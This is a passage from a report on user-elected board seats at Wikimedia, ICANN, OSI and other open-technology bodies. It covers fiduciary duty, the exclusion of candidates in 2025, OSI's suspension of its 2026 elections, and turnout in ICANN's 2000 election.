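# What user-elected seats on technology governance boards have actually accomplished

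## What a user-elected seat is and how to judge what it accomplished

A user-elected seat is a place on an organisation's board that its users, contributors or members fill by voting. Wikipedia's editors, for example, vote on trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates the site. In 2000, internet users around the world chose five directors of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a standard definition of open-source software, held board votes for more than a decade. Members elect the whole board of the Python Software Foundation (PSF), which supports the Python programming language, and of the OpenStreetMap Foundation (OSMF), which supports a free world map that volunteers draw. Cooperatives, which belong to their workers or customers, usually choose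 their boards in much the same way.

Other directors hold appointed seats, which the board itself, a founder, a sponsor or an outside body fills. People who favour user-elected seats expect the holders to raise matters that appointed directors would not. These organisations now have a long enough record to check whether they do. That record is also relevant to a newer proposal that the users of AI models should elect some of the people who oversee how those models respond and act.

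### What a board does, and whom a director serves

A board is the small group with final legal authority over an organisation. It appoints the chief executive, who directs the staff in the daily work, and it approves the budget. According to The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, Wikimedia's trustees review the chief executive's progress and approve or reject the plan and budget that the chief executive presents each year. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) divides responsibility in the same way. Its executive director manages day-to-day affairs "at the direction of the Board" (OSI, *Organization & Operations*, 2009), and its directors are volunteers with jobs elsewhere.

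An elected director gets one vote on the matters that reach the board, but no personal authority over any employee. Staff also prepare much of what directors read before they vote. For example, under a board agreement the Open Source Initiative used around 2021, directors could expect agendas and packets of papers from the staff they supervised.

A user-elected director may not simply carry out the voters' wishes, because every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the organisation and its purpose and not for the people who elected them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Amended Bylaws Articles IV & V (2020)* name two parts of this duty under Florida law. The duty of care is, roughly, to decide attentively and on adequate information, and the duty of loyalty is to put the organisation's interests ahead of one's own or anyone else's. The same bylaws require new trustees to resign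 within two weeks from any board or paid position at groups affiliated with Wikimedia. Under ICANN's bylaws in force when internet users voted (ICANN, 2000), directors served as individuals "and not as representatives of the subordinate entity that selected them", and ICANNWiki's *ICANN Board* gives substantially the same rule for directors today.

A candidate might promise to vote against any cut to a grants programme, win, and then learn from the accounts that the organisation cannot pay its staff without cutting it. A delegate would be bound by the promise, but a director must vote for the cut if they honestly judge it best for the organisation. Voters can still elect someone whose judgement resembles their own, and that person may reach the conclusion they would have wanted without taking instructions. But a director has not failed at the job merely by disappointing voters.

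Fiduciary duty also matters before anyone takes a seat. Wikimedia's bylaws require the board to ensure that the selection of trustees complies with its fiduciary duties, and the board must refuse a candidate who doesn't meet the bylaws' requirements. OSI cites a duty to protect the organisation from "potential disruption" on the same page where it explains that its board makes the final appointments. At least where the sitting board makes the final decision, it can therefore use a duty that restrains elected directors as a reason to reject an election winner.

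### Binding, advisory and indirect elections

Whether the board has final authority depends mostly on whether the organisation has legal members. These are people or bodies with enforceable rights under law and the bylaws, such as the right to elect or remove directors. Many organisations call supporters "members" even though they have no such rights, which causes much confusion.

In a binding election, the winners take their seats by right. OSMF is a company under the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006. Its members elect the directors, may propose motions at general meetings and have to agree to major changes, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Strategic working group/Articles of Association Review*. In 2020, when the board wanted to let ordinary members sit on its committees, it had to ask the membership to amend the articles, as *Clarification of Proposed Amendment to the Articles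 of Association* (apm-wa, 2020) explains.

The Python Software Foundation (PSF) similarly has legal members. Under an early set of bylaws, since replaced, a majority of the voting members could remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. More recently, the PSF (2024) put a package of bylaw changes to its voting members. These members also have a right to request a list of their fellow voters with email addresses, which anyone organising against a sitting board would need. The PSF (2025) gave notice that its board, citing privacy law, had amended that right to put conditions on how the list is used. So the board can change some of its members' rights on its own, even though they are legal members.

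In an advisory election, the sitting board may accept or refuse the result. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the clearest example, because the relevant article of its *Bylaws* (2006) reads in full: "This corporation shall have no members." A majority of the board elects each new director. Yet OSI's *Elections of the Board of Directors* (2014) describes most directors as "elected by OSI's members", then adds that the results are advisory. Both statements are accurate if "member" means a legal member in the bylaws and a person who has joined as a supporter on the elections page. The legal term for OSI's board is "self-perpetuating", meaning that it chooses its own successors even if it consults a vote first.

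Under the Wikimedia Foundation's 2005 bylaws, volunteers who had contributed to a project, applied for membership and paid dues could vote as members. The board later voted unanimously to remove all reference to membership rights. Wikipedia's *Wikimedia Foundation* attributes the change to trouble meeting the registration requirements of Florida law. Since the 2020 amendments, the bylaws have provided for a "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process", but the board decides who may take part and makes the appointments.

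ICANN's election of 2000 does not fit this pattern neatly. ICANN had no legal members either, and its bylaws said so, "notwithstanding the use of the term 'Member'" elsewhere in the document. But the bylaws also required that the five people whom users selected "shall be seated", which made the vote binding. The arrangement was temporary, since the five terms ran out in 2002 and none of the five could stay on after that date even if nobody had chosen a successor. A vote can therefore be binding without legal members, but its force depends on a clause that the board can let lapse or rewrite.

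Today ICANN uses an indirect election, in which a smaller body chooses the director on users' behalf. At-Large, ICANN's name for individual internet users and the structures that represent them, fills one place on the board, Seat 15. According to ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection Home*, twenty people made the most recent choice, in February 2026: the fifteen members of the At-Large Advisory Committee and the chairs of five regional organisations. They selected Justine Chew, a Malaysian lawyer. Users may not have chosen all twenty, since ICANN's Nominating Committee also appoints people to the advisory committee and had twice appointed Chew. The Empowered Community formally seats the director. A speaker at an ICANN forum (2026) explained that it is a mechanism through which five of ICANN's constituent bodies can enforce their powers under California law.

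In most years, the difference between a binding and an advisory vote does not show. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) says in its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) that its board "has generally adopted the electorate's recommendations", and *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reports that Wikimedia's board had generally not interfered either. The difference matters when board and electorate disagree, as they did at Wikimedia in 2025, when the board took two candidates off the ballot, and at OSI, which called off its 2026 election.

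| Body | User-elected seats out of total | Who votes | Does the vote bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | 6 of 12 in October 2025; the bylaws allow up to 8 of 16 | Editors, choosing from a shortlist that affiliated groups draw up | No, advisory |
| ICANN in 2000 | 5 of 19 | Internet users who registered as At Large members | Yes, for a single term |
| ICANN in 2026 | 1 of 16 voting seats | 15 committee members and 5 regional chairs | Indirect election; the Empowered Community seats the winner |
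| Open Source Initiative | 8 of 12, with no election in 2026 | Individual members fill 4 seats, affiliated organisations 4 | No, advisory |
| Python Software Foundation | 11 of 11 | Contributing, Supporting and Fellow members who affirm that they intend to vote | Yes |
| OpenStreetMap Foundation | 7 of 7 | Dues-paying members | Yes |
| A typical cooperative | Most or all seats | Worker-owners, or customers who hold a share | Yes |

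Some of these totals change. *Union process progresses, unanswered questions about Littler Mendelson remain* (Kolbe and HaeB, 2026) reported the departure of an appointed trustee, after which Wikimedia's board was down to ten people by August 2026. The PSF's figure comes from the staggered terms it introduced, which split the directors elected by members into groups of four, four and three (Python Software Foundation, 2017).

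### Who the "users" are

Most of these electorates exclude many of the technology's users. Wikipedia reaches more than 1.5 billion devices a month, according to a farewell message from departing trustee Raju Narisetti, but only editors can vote in Wikimedia's elections. Writing programs in Python does not qualify someone to vote at the Python Software Foundation either. According to *The 2025 PSF Board Election is Open!* (2025), the foundation limited that year's ballot to Contributing members, who do volunteer work, Supporting members, who give money, and Fellows, whom it honours for long service. Anyone with a free account can edit OpenStreetMap, but Wikipedia's *OpenStreetMap Foundation* notes that membership of the foundation is separate, and only members can vote for its board.

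ICANN in 2000 came closest to an electorate of ordinary users, since its membership programme was open to internet users worldwide and required no record of contribution. ICANN's *At Large Membership and Elections* (2000) reports over 158,000 applications, of which more than 76,000 became active memberships before the deadline. These members were a tiny share of everyone online, and people willing to register months ahead to vote on the management of domain names are not a random sample of internet users.

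Most of the evidence comes from elections in which the voters build or pay for the thing being governed. These voters know the organisation better than casual customers do and have more to lose from its mistakes, but they may also want different things. For example, only editors vote in Wikimedia's elections, and readers can disagree with them about where its money should go.

### A test of accomplishment

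In this report, a seat counts as having accomplished something if its holder changed a decision, made information public or helped to replace the organisation's leaders. If the records show none of these, the seat is described as having no traceable effect.

An elected director should be credited with changing a decision only if there is some sign of what the board or staff had intended beforehand, the director did something about it (such as making a proposal, voting or objecting publicly), and the outcome was different. A director should be credited with providing information if voters or the public learned something because of the director that the organisation had kept to itself. Crediting a director with replacing a leader, meaning the chief executive or the chair of the board, needs particular care. Two chief executives joined Wikimedia during Narisetti's nine years as a trustee, while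 elected trustees were also on the board. But Narisetti, who held an appointed seat, chaired the committee that selected the two executives. Crediting the elected trustees with the change would require evidence of what they themselves did.

An elected director can meet this test by changing a decision for the worse, or by exposing something that had good reason to stay private, because the test measures only whether the director had an effect. It also leaves out any value the election itself may have, such as making people more willing to accept decisions from a board they helped choose. That benefit is plausible, but OSI's leadership concluded in 2026 that its advisory elections had "diminished trust".

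How much elected directors can do by voting alone depends on how many of them there are. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require a majority of all directors for certain policy decisions, which means nine of the sixteen voting directors. The At-Large director's vote decides such a question only when the other fifteen have split eight to seven in favour. The five elected directors of 2000 needed five allies to reach a majority on a board of nineteen. Six trustees on a board of twelve can block a motion that needs a simple majority if they vote together, but they cannot pass one alone. Where elected directors are a small minority, any influence they have will mostly come from persuasion or publicity.

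### Two weaknesses in the evidence

No one can observe how the same board would have acted without the elected seat. If an elected director opposes a project and the project dies, it may have been dying anyway. Comparisons can help, but each has an obvious flaw. One can compare a board before and after it gained or lost elected directors, as at ICANN around 2002, but the organisation's money, staff and political surroundings changed over the same years. One can also compare the PSF, where the vote is binding, with OSI, where it is not, but the two do different work, and a body that gives its members legal rights probably has a different culture from one that doesn't. At the PSF and OSMF, every director holds an elected seat, so there are no appointed colleagues to compare them with. The most persuasive cases are likely to be those in which a named director did something specific, on the record,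 that other directors were resisting.

The record covers open conflict better than private influence. Within three weeks of Wikimedia's removal of the two candidates in 2025, there were petitions with more than 200 individual signatures, statements from former trustees and a long newspaper report. But there is no record when a director talks a chief executive out of a bad idea over the telephone, or when a staff member drops a proposal because the elected directors would never accept it. This last kind of influence may be the most common and is certainly the hardest to document.

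Published votes are of limited use in judging what an elected member accomplished. The Python Software Foundation publishes tallies without names, such as the 11-0-0 vote by which its board confirmed the 2025 election. ICANN must publish how each director voted on policies that substantially affect the internet, but its bylaws let the board withhold personnel and legal matters, including the hiring or dismissal of a chief executive. Wikimedia's December 2020 resolution lists ten votes by name, all approving the new bylaws. One is from Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, who had said publicly weeks earlier that he would support only a version that "explicitly includes community voting". The amended articles do not mention community voting, but they forbid the board to appoint a new trustee of its own choosing if such trustees would then outnumber those from the community process. Kolbe and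 colleagues trace this clause to the debate over the draft. Readers can't tell from the ten approvals whether an elected trustee, Wales, the editors who had protested, or someone else won that concession.

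## Who decides which candidates may stand, and whether the vote binds

In December 2020, Wikimedia's board added a clause to its bylaws that limits how many trustees the board can appoint on its own. The clause does not specify who may stand for the other seats, and in October 2025 the board removed two of six finalists from the ballot. In March 2025, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) left three candidates out of its count after people had voted. Neither board overturned the result of a count, so checking only how often these boards accept the voters' choice would miss both cases.

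### How Wikimedia's voters lost their hold on the rules

Volunteers could at first become legal members of the Wikimedia Foundation, until the board removed membership from the bylaws. Kolbe and colleagues cite the 2006 controversy over membership as the background to today's non-binding votes. Volunteers still voted for trustees afterwards, but they had lost any say over the bylaws, because the trustees of a foundation without members can change them by their own vote.

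The board used that power in December 2020. Until then, the bylaws had referred to "community voting" for some seats and "a process determined by Affiliates collectively" for others. Affiliates are groups in the Wikimedia movement, such as Wikimedia Deutschland in Germany. The old bylaws also required trustees from these two routes to form a majority of the board, not counting Jimmy Wales's seat. The new text replaced both phrases with a vaguer "nomination process" and dropped the standing majority rule. After protests, the board added a weaker clause, which could still let appointed trustees outnumber the rest through resignations or a delayed election.

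During the debate, Wales had argued that the board's biggest problem was "a lack of community representation and control", not a shortage of expertise. Editors kept voting in large numbers after the change. In 2022 and 2024, affiliates shortened the list when too many people applied, editors ranked the remaining candidates, and the foundation mostly stayed out of choosing who could stand. But this was now custom, because the bylaws no longer required the board to hold a vote of editors.

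### Six finalists become four

The 2025 election was for the seats of two departing trustees, Mike Peel and Shani Evenstein Sigalov. Seventeen people applied, twelve were eligible, and the affiliates picked six of those for the ballot. According to The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025), a blog post about the dispute, the timetable announced in May had editors voting in August and September. Background checks would follow in October and November, only for the candidates voters had selected.

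On 10 August the *Jerusalem Post* published an article about social media posts by one of the finalists, the Iraqi editor Ravan Al-Taie, on the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza. A few other outlets picked up the story. Al-Taie later posted a defence, saying the article had distorted her words and mistranslated Arabic expressions.

Eleven days after the article appeared, and six days before voting was due to open, the board's Governance Committee and the Elections Committee announced that the checks would now take place before the vote, and postponed voting to 8 October. They cited the foundation's "increased visibility and potential higher risks to individuals". They also said that none of the other six applicants would replace a finalist who failed the checks.

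On 1 October the board adopted a written policy for reviewing candidates. Under it, the foundation's lawyers consider, among other questions, whether a candidate might create "reputational, financial, operational, or other types of risk". Two days later the board's chair, Nataliia Tymkiv, announced the ballot, listing four names and encouraging "all other 8 eligible candidates" to consider standing in future (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025). Those eight were the two finalists whom the board had removed and the six applicants whom the affiliates had passed over. Readers had to compare lists to discover that Al-Taie and Lane Rasberry, a long-standing editor of English Wikipedia, were missing.

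Besides the individual editors who protested, twenty groups within the movement signed petitions supporting one or both candidates. Many signatories promised to boycott the vote. Two editors who commented during voting found participation roughly level with earlier years, so any effect of the boycott is hard to see. The voting system did not allow blank ballots, so some editors voted and then asked officials to invalidate their votes. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) reported in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* that Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński won the two seats.

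### Was the board unable to seat them, or unwilling?

Some vetting is easy to justify. A charity has to know whether future trustees meet the legal requirements, and it has reason to worry about the safety of people it puts in the public eye. The board also wanted trustees who understood their duties and could keep confidences.

Its main argument, though, was that under the old order of steps, editors might elect someone who then failed the checks, and the board would have to refuse the winner. Two trustees, Lorenzo Losa and Maciej Nadzikiewicz, explained this in an interview with Soni (2025), in *The BoT bump*, and acknowledged that no such case had occurred.

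This is a good reason to vet candidates before the vote, and an equally good reason to vet them before the affiliates draw up a shortlist, as Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's second-largest organisation, asked the board to do in future. In 2025 the board rejected two of the six people the affiliates had shortlisted. They were not replaced, so editors had four candidates for two seats.

The argument also depends on what it means for a board to be unable to seat someone. If the law bars a candidate, the board has no choice. But Losa and Nadzikiewicz said the decision rested on the assessment the board had described, which included "subjective criteria" such as judgement and discretion. They did not say that either finalist had failed a legal requirement. A board that rejects a candidate because it doubts their judgement is choosing not to seat them. Elections normally leave that choice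 to the voters, although voters don't see what an interview or background check reveals.

Critics suspected that incumbents were choosing their own colleagues. The membership of the Governance Committee, which unanimously recommended the removals, complicates this. Losa and Evenstein Sigalov had both reached the board through the community and affiliate process, and only the committee's chair, Raju Narisetti, held an appointed seat. Evenstein Sigalov was also leaving the board, so she had no seat of her own to protect. The full board's vote was also unanimous, and half of its twelve trustees held user-elected seats, so appointed trustees did not impose the removals on elected ones.

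That doesn't clear the board of the suspicion, because elected trustees are incumbents too. And if trustees unite behind a decision after debating it, a unanimous vote doesn't show how many of them opposed it at first. Losa and Nadzikiewicz said that the committee and the board had each debated the matter before the vote. They denied that the board vets candidates for unanimity and said that dissent was not uncommon, but they also described trustees as people who must "make and stick to difficult decisions" together. Tymkiv's announcement had called for "a strongly unified board".

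It is also unclear whether the board removed Rasberry because he was a critic. By his account, the board cited his lack of experience in collective decision-making on the wikis, offered training and invited him to stand again in two years. Samuel Klein, one of several movement veterans who objected, replied that this made no sense for someone with more than fifteen years of editing and 60,000 edits.

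Victoria Doronina, a trustee from the community process, then gave different reasons on a public mailing list. She wrote as an individual and relied on public information. According to The Wikipedian, Rasberry's campaign material had proposed a "Right to Information" project and encouraged editors to send him requests for information. Doronina took this as a plan to disclose confidential material, which a trustee may not do. Rasberry told Soni that openness "does not mean making private information public". He also said he had offered to leave The Signpost, the newspaper he helped produce, to remove a conflict of interest.

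Voters had no way to find out whether other trustees read his platform as Doronina did. If those trustees did, the board excluded him partly for what he promised voters. Otherwise, it excluded him only for the official reason, which seems weak for someone with his record.

The board said its silence protected the candidates' privacy and the integrity of the process. The privacy argument fits Al-Taie, who said she and the chair had agreed not to discuss the reasons in public. It is much weaker for Rasberry, who had publicly consented to any disclosure because "saying anything is better and safer for me than the ...", and who later said the foundation had asked him not to publish its reasons. The Wikipedian said the board was right to be concerned about Al-Taie's posts but wrong not to say so. It also repeated speculation, for which there is no evidence, that the board had removed Rasberry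 to avoid singling out Al-Taie. An official explanation would have left less room for such speculation.

Doronina's message gave voters one trustee's reasons before voting closed. Losa quickly clarified that Doronina had not written in an official capacity. Al-Taie filed a conduct complaint against her, alleging breach of confidentiality and defamation. The committee that received it seemed likely to decline the case. Doronina later suspended herself from most of her activities until the end of the year.

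### An independent panel or stricter entry rules

James Heilman, an elected trustee whom the board had removed a decade earlier, proposed that editors elect an independent group to oversee who may stand. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements, and the foundation's lawyers and trust and safety staff would give them the details of each case. Someone outside the board could then check its reasons without exposing a candidate's private life. Al-Taie separately asked for a fair way to appeal.

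The panel would be less of a change than it first appears, because community-selected trustees already formed a majority on the committee that considered the confidential results. It would add independence, since its members would not have to work beside the winners or answer for the foundation's reputation. But voters would still have to trust people who could not give their reasons, and the board would keep the final decision unless it changed the bylaws. The panel would have the most influence if it could say publicly that it disagreed with a removal, even without explaining why.

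Soni asked whether the board would accept external oversight. Losa and Nadzikiewicz replied that the board was committed to reform and open to proposals, but had no specific ideas yet. On 17 July 2026 the board published its own proposal, which would make it harder to stand as a candidate.

Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union*, reproduced the draft. Candidates would need fluent English, a Wikimedia account at least four years old and a completed training module, among other requirements. They would also need at least two years' experience, within the previous six, in one of several kinds of office:

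- a seat on the board of the foundation, its endowment, or another organisation at least a tenth of the foundation's size;
- a position of trust on a Wikimedia project, such as membership of an arbitration committee, which rules on disputes between editors;
- the chair of an affiliate that employs full-time staff, or two consecutive terms on its governing body;
- a place on certain movement committees, or a post as adviser to one of the board's own committees.

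Someone who had edited for twenty years without holding any such office could not stand. Under the draft, people would at least know before applying whether they met the criteria, which they did not in the 2025 process. But the draft might not have prevented the 2025 dispute. Al-Taie already belonged to several movement committees, so she may well have met the experience requirement, and the draft criteria do not rule out a later review of a candidate's judgement.

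The rules could also shift the contest for board seats to the selection of people for qualifying roles. In a comment beneath the article, one editor promised to support just about any administrator in good standing who applied to become a "bureaucrat", one of the qualifying roles, so that more people could eventually run for the board. Another editor replied that the role is much easier to get on some of the several hundred Wikimedia projects than on others. The criteria were still a draft when these comments appeared in early August, and a third editor noted that the board expected to refine them. It is not clear whether the board has since adopted or softened them.

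### The agreement that arrived after voting closed

OSI ran its 2025 election in the opposite order, holding the vote before the decisive eligibility test. It had held advisory votes since 2012 or 2013, with individual supporters and affiliated organisations voting as separate electorates. In 2025, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana ran on a joint platform. Kuhn works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, and Fontana is a lawyer at the software company Red Hat and a former OSI director.

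Their most significant proposal, according to the news site FOSS Force (2025), was to repeal the Open Source AI Definition. OSI had recently adopted the definition, which sets out what people must be free to do with an AI system for it to count as open source. Critics objected that developers could meet it without releasing all of their training data.

Kuhn and Fontana also wanted to change the agreement that directors of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) sign. Under the version OSI published around 2021, directors are expected to disagree during deliberation but then to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". Fontana called this a code of silence.

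Before the agreement became an issue, OSI had already advertised the wrong mix of seats. FOSS Force reported that OSI's website listed one affiliate seat and two individual seats throughout the nomination period. OSI corrected this at about the time voting began, and the election filled two affiliate seats and one individual seat.

About an hour after voting closed at 10:00 Pacific time on 17 March, candidates received an email saying they had to sign the board agreement within two days to have their names considered in the count. Kuhn (2025) reproduced the email in full in *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* and wrote that OSI had told candidates at two compulsory orientation meetings in February that only the winners would need to sign. In a later post, *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Kuhn (2025) added that Fontana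 had asked specifically about this and that the board's chair, Tracy Hinds, had confirmed it aloud.

Kuhn and Fontana each returned a copy with the disputed clause struck out. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed after the deadline. OSI removed all three before counting the votes. Its announcement (OSI, 2025) gave the reasons but not the names. The winners were Ruth Suehle, McCoy Smith and Carlo Piana, a sitting director who had helped write the AI definition.

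OSI's leaders defended the decision in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*. The executive director, Stefano Maffulli, said OSI had heard during voting that some candidates might not intend to sign the agreement. He said signing was now mandatory. Hinds said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years, and that Kuhn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible by refusing it. Maffulli rejected Kuhn's claim to have signed, saying the document Kuhn returned was not the one every other candidate and director had accepted.

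### Was the agreement a fair condition?

The clause has reasonable defenders. In a discussion on OSI's forum, *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*, one participant said that many nonprofit boards expect members to argue in private and support the outcome in public. The participant added that staff have to carry out the board's decisions, and a director who complains about them in public makes that harder. A supporter of the reform platform replied that if OSI decided to review licences it had already approved, the clause, read literally, would prevent directors from conceding in public that any of those approvals had been a mistake. They could join the review only to defend the approvals. The supporter wanted directors to be able to dissent respectfully in public instead of having to feign agreement or resign.

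If Kuhn and Fontana had signed the agreement, they could still have proposed repealing the AI definition at a board meeting. But if the board had rejected the proposal, the agreement could have stopped them from telling their voters about the decision and criticizing it. That is a real restriction, but they could have accepted it and argued for changing the agreement from inside the board.

OSI's timing is harder to defend. It could have asked for signatures at nomination if signing was a condition of standing, or after the vote if it was a condition of serving. Kuhn pointed out that the vote was advisory, so the board was free to ignore the result. Ian Kelling, who voted for Fontana, had helped write a board agreement for the Free Software Foundation. In *Really horrible from OSI* (IanKelling, 2025), a comment on the news site LWN, he objected that the foundation does not make new directors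 sign before they join or use inflexible deadlines to disqualify candidates.

Counting the votes before excluding candidates would have been more awkward for the board, because if Kuhn or Fontana had won, it would have had to reject a known winner whose level of support everyone could see. OSI used a form of single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates. Deleting a candidate before the count moves each ballot that ranked that candidate first to its next choice, and the published result doesn't show the original preference. Of the 48 affiliate ballots and 159 individual ballots OSI reported, 12 were empty. Some of these may have come from people who had ranked only the excluded candidates, but they may equally have been blank from the start. Nobody outside OSI can tell whether the exclusions changed who won.

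In the discussion *Announcing the new directors of OSI board*, Fung, an affiliate's representative, asked for the original results with every candidate included. Another participant sympathised with OSI for having to deal with "such adversarial people". A petition later asked OSI to release the full count, and in July 2025 Kuhn wrote that OSI was still withholding it.

Wikimedia kept its reasons for excluding candidates secret, while OSI published its reasons but kept the votes secret. The evidence for the critics' charge of screening out opponents is stronger against OSI than against Wikimedia. Maffulli's own explanation shows that OSI introduced the early deadline because it had heard that some candidates would refuse to sign, and the candidates known to object were the ones who wanted to reverse its policy on AI. Hensel's exclusion suggests that OSI applied the deadline to everyone, but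 it does not explain why the deadline had to come before the count.

In April 2025 the board publicly acknowledged "limitations and corner cases in our procedures" and said that in future it would check eligibility before voting began, partly by asking candidates to sign an agreement when they were nominated. This would have avoided the worst of the 2025 dispute. But four months later Wikimedia moved its own checks ahead of the vote and provoked a boycott, so an early check does not satisfy critics if the board can still reject people for reasons it will not give.

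### OSI stops holding elections

OSI never used its new procedure. On 16 January 2026, its interim executive director, Deb Bryant, proposed that the board suspend that spring's election. OSI's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026) gives three reasons. Only one of the three employees who used to run elections still worked there, which made mistakes more likely. A permanent executive director would soon arrive, and settling in would be difficult while the board was also changing. Finally, Bryant believed that public elections had not achieved their original purpose.

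The board agreed to the suspension, though one director, Josh Berkus, opposed it. The three winners of the 2025 vote, Piana, Suehle and Smith, were present and supported it. As with the removals at Wikimedia, directors who had reached the board through a vote helped to limit the next vote.

Simon Phipps, a guest at the meeting, reminded the directors that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had begun holding elections because it had not seemed reasonable for a few people to choose the board. OSI had also hoped that a large voting membership would show that it represented the whole open-source world, but the membership never became large enough. In its public statement, OSI called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". The turnout supports the claim that they represented only a small group. But without an election, the choice returns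 to the sitting directors, a much smaller group than the voters.

Outsiders also disagreed. On the Open Source Initiative forum, a community member who had seen no major fault in the 2025 election blamed the trouble on a misunderstanding of the board's role. This person thought some candidates treated a seat as a way to pursue their own agendas, when the job was to oversee finance, legal matters and policy. They suggested requiring candidates to agree in writing to the limits of the role when they stand.

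Most readers who commented on LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) were less forgiving. One complained that OSI had waited most of a year and then acted only when another election was approaching. Kelling had criticized the 2025 exclusions, but he thought this complaint was unfair to a board of part-time volunteers. Another reader, who had twice stood for Wikimedia's board, thought OSI was repeating Wikimedia's troubles of the 2010s.

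In February the board set up a working group to review how OSI chooses directors. All six initial members were sitting directors, according to OSI's *2026-02-20 Board Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting the board accepted offers from two directors, Chris Aniszczyk and Anne-Marie Scott, to stay on until October 2026, since no election would take place that spring. Scott was also in the working group. The group did survey the public on how the board should select and seat directors, with recommendations to the full board promised for September (OSI, 2026).

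OSI has changed how it describes itself. An older page on its website said that a "member-elected board of directors" managed the organisation. The opening of OSI's *Board of Directors* page now refers only to "a board of directors". Wikimedia Deutschland had suggested a similar correction in 2025, when it asked the Wikimedia Foundation to call its process a "Board selection process" instead of an election.

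On 2 December 2026, OSI published an update from the working group, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (OSI, 2026). The accompanying summary endorses governance "aligned with our bylaws" and with the needs of the ecosystem, but does not mention elections, which the bylaws do not require OSI to hold.

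## How many people vote, and how few can win a seat

When OSI suspended its elections, it complained that they represented only a small group. Low participation also means a candidate can win with fewer votes. Turnout is the number of votes cast divided by the number of people on the roll, the list of those entitled to vote, so it depends partly on how an organisation draws up the roll. ICANN's October 2000 election illustrates both points.

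### Two steps to an ICANN vote

On 25 February 2000, ICANN opened free registration to internet users worldwide. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email and postal address could join, according to CBS News' *Critic Elected To Internet Board*. ICANN's board had heard warnings that few people would care about domain names, and wanted at least 5,000 members before going ahead. When registration closed on 31 July, the regional totals published by ICANN (2000) added up to 158,593.

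After registering, applicants had to activate their membership before they could vote. ICANN emailed each applicant a member number and a password and sent a PIN by post, and the applicant had to enter all three on ICANN's website by 8 September. The letter made it harder for one person to register many times under invented addresses, but it also prevented some genuine applicants from voting. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), an independent review by researchers and campaign groups in several countries, reports that 10,334 letters came back undelivered. Other letters probably went missing, particularly in countries that don't use the Roman alphabet. Some applicants never realised they had to activate their membership, and others confused the PIN with the password.

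Overloaded servers kept more people from registering. ICANN had designed them for about 100 registrations a day, with peaks of 500, but they took in 24,310 on the busiest day. They came close to breaking down for much of July, and nobody knows how many people gave up. ICANN still kept to its deadline because postponing it would have ruled out an election that year.

From 1 to 10 October, 34,035 people voted online. ICANN announced a turnout of close to 45%, which is correct as a share of the 76,502 people who had activated their memberships. Turnout among everyone who had registered was 21.5%. About one in 12,000 of the roughly 407 million people then online voted.

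ICANN's contractor, election.com, compared the 45% turnout with the 13 to 18% it usually saw in private elections and credited the internet for the difference. The comparison flatters ICANN, because anyone who had waited for a letter, entered three codes and kept them until October was already more committed than the average member of a professional society. The lower figure better reflects how well the election served the people who had wanted to take part, although it includes some duplicate registrations and leaves out everyone who couldn't get through to the servers.

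| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Turnout of activated | Turnout of registered | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | 16.5% | Nii Quaynor, 67 votes |
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | 18.9% | Masanobu Katoh, 13,913 |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | 31.5% | Andy Müller-Maguhn, almost 6,000 |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | 21.6% | Ivan Moura Campos, 946 |
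| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | 16.0% | Karl Auerbach, 1,075 first choices |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | 21.5% | |

Voters ranked the candidates in their region. If nobody had a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate was eliminated and those ballots went to the voters' next choices. Four of the winners had a majority on the first count. Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco Systems and a fierce critic of ICANN, needed six counts, according to JPNIC's *Results of ICANN At Large Membership Election*.

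Each region chose one director, whatever its size, so a single African vote carried about 136 times the weight of one from Asia and the Pacific. Quaynor won the African seat with 67 votes, as ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) reported, while Katoh received more than 200 times as many in Asia and the Pacific.

The inequality arose because ICANN's bylaws guaranteed every region a place on the board. The technical and business groups that chose nine other directors had filled their seats without regard to geography, so the five user-elected seats had to satisfy the requirement alone. The committee that designed the rules assumed that a later, worldwide vote for four more seats could restore some balance, but ICANN abolished its elected seats without holding that vote.

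### The Japanese and German registration drives

Japan had only 338 registered members on 22 May 2000, about the same as South Korea. Many people in Japan's internet industry feared that Jun Murai, the only Japanese director on ICANN's board, would soon leave and that nobody from Japan would replace him. Companies and industry associations formed the Japan ICANN Forum, with strong support from the telecommunications ministry. The forum published instructions in Japanese for registering and voting. Its member companies emailed their employees urging them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo! Japan's front page linked to the forum's site and probably brought in even more people. By 31 July Japan had 38,931 registrations, about a quarter of the world total.

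China reacted to Japan's lead with a campaign that reportedly included a prize draw for a free computer. Chinese registrations rose from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later, and this rush contributed to the overload that kept people elsewhere from registering.

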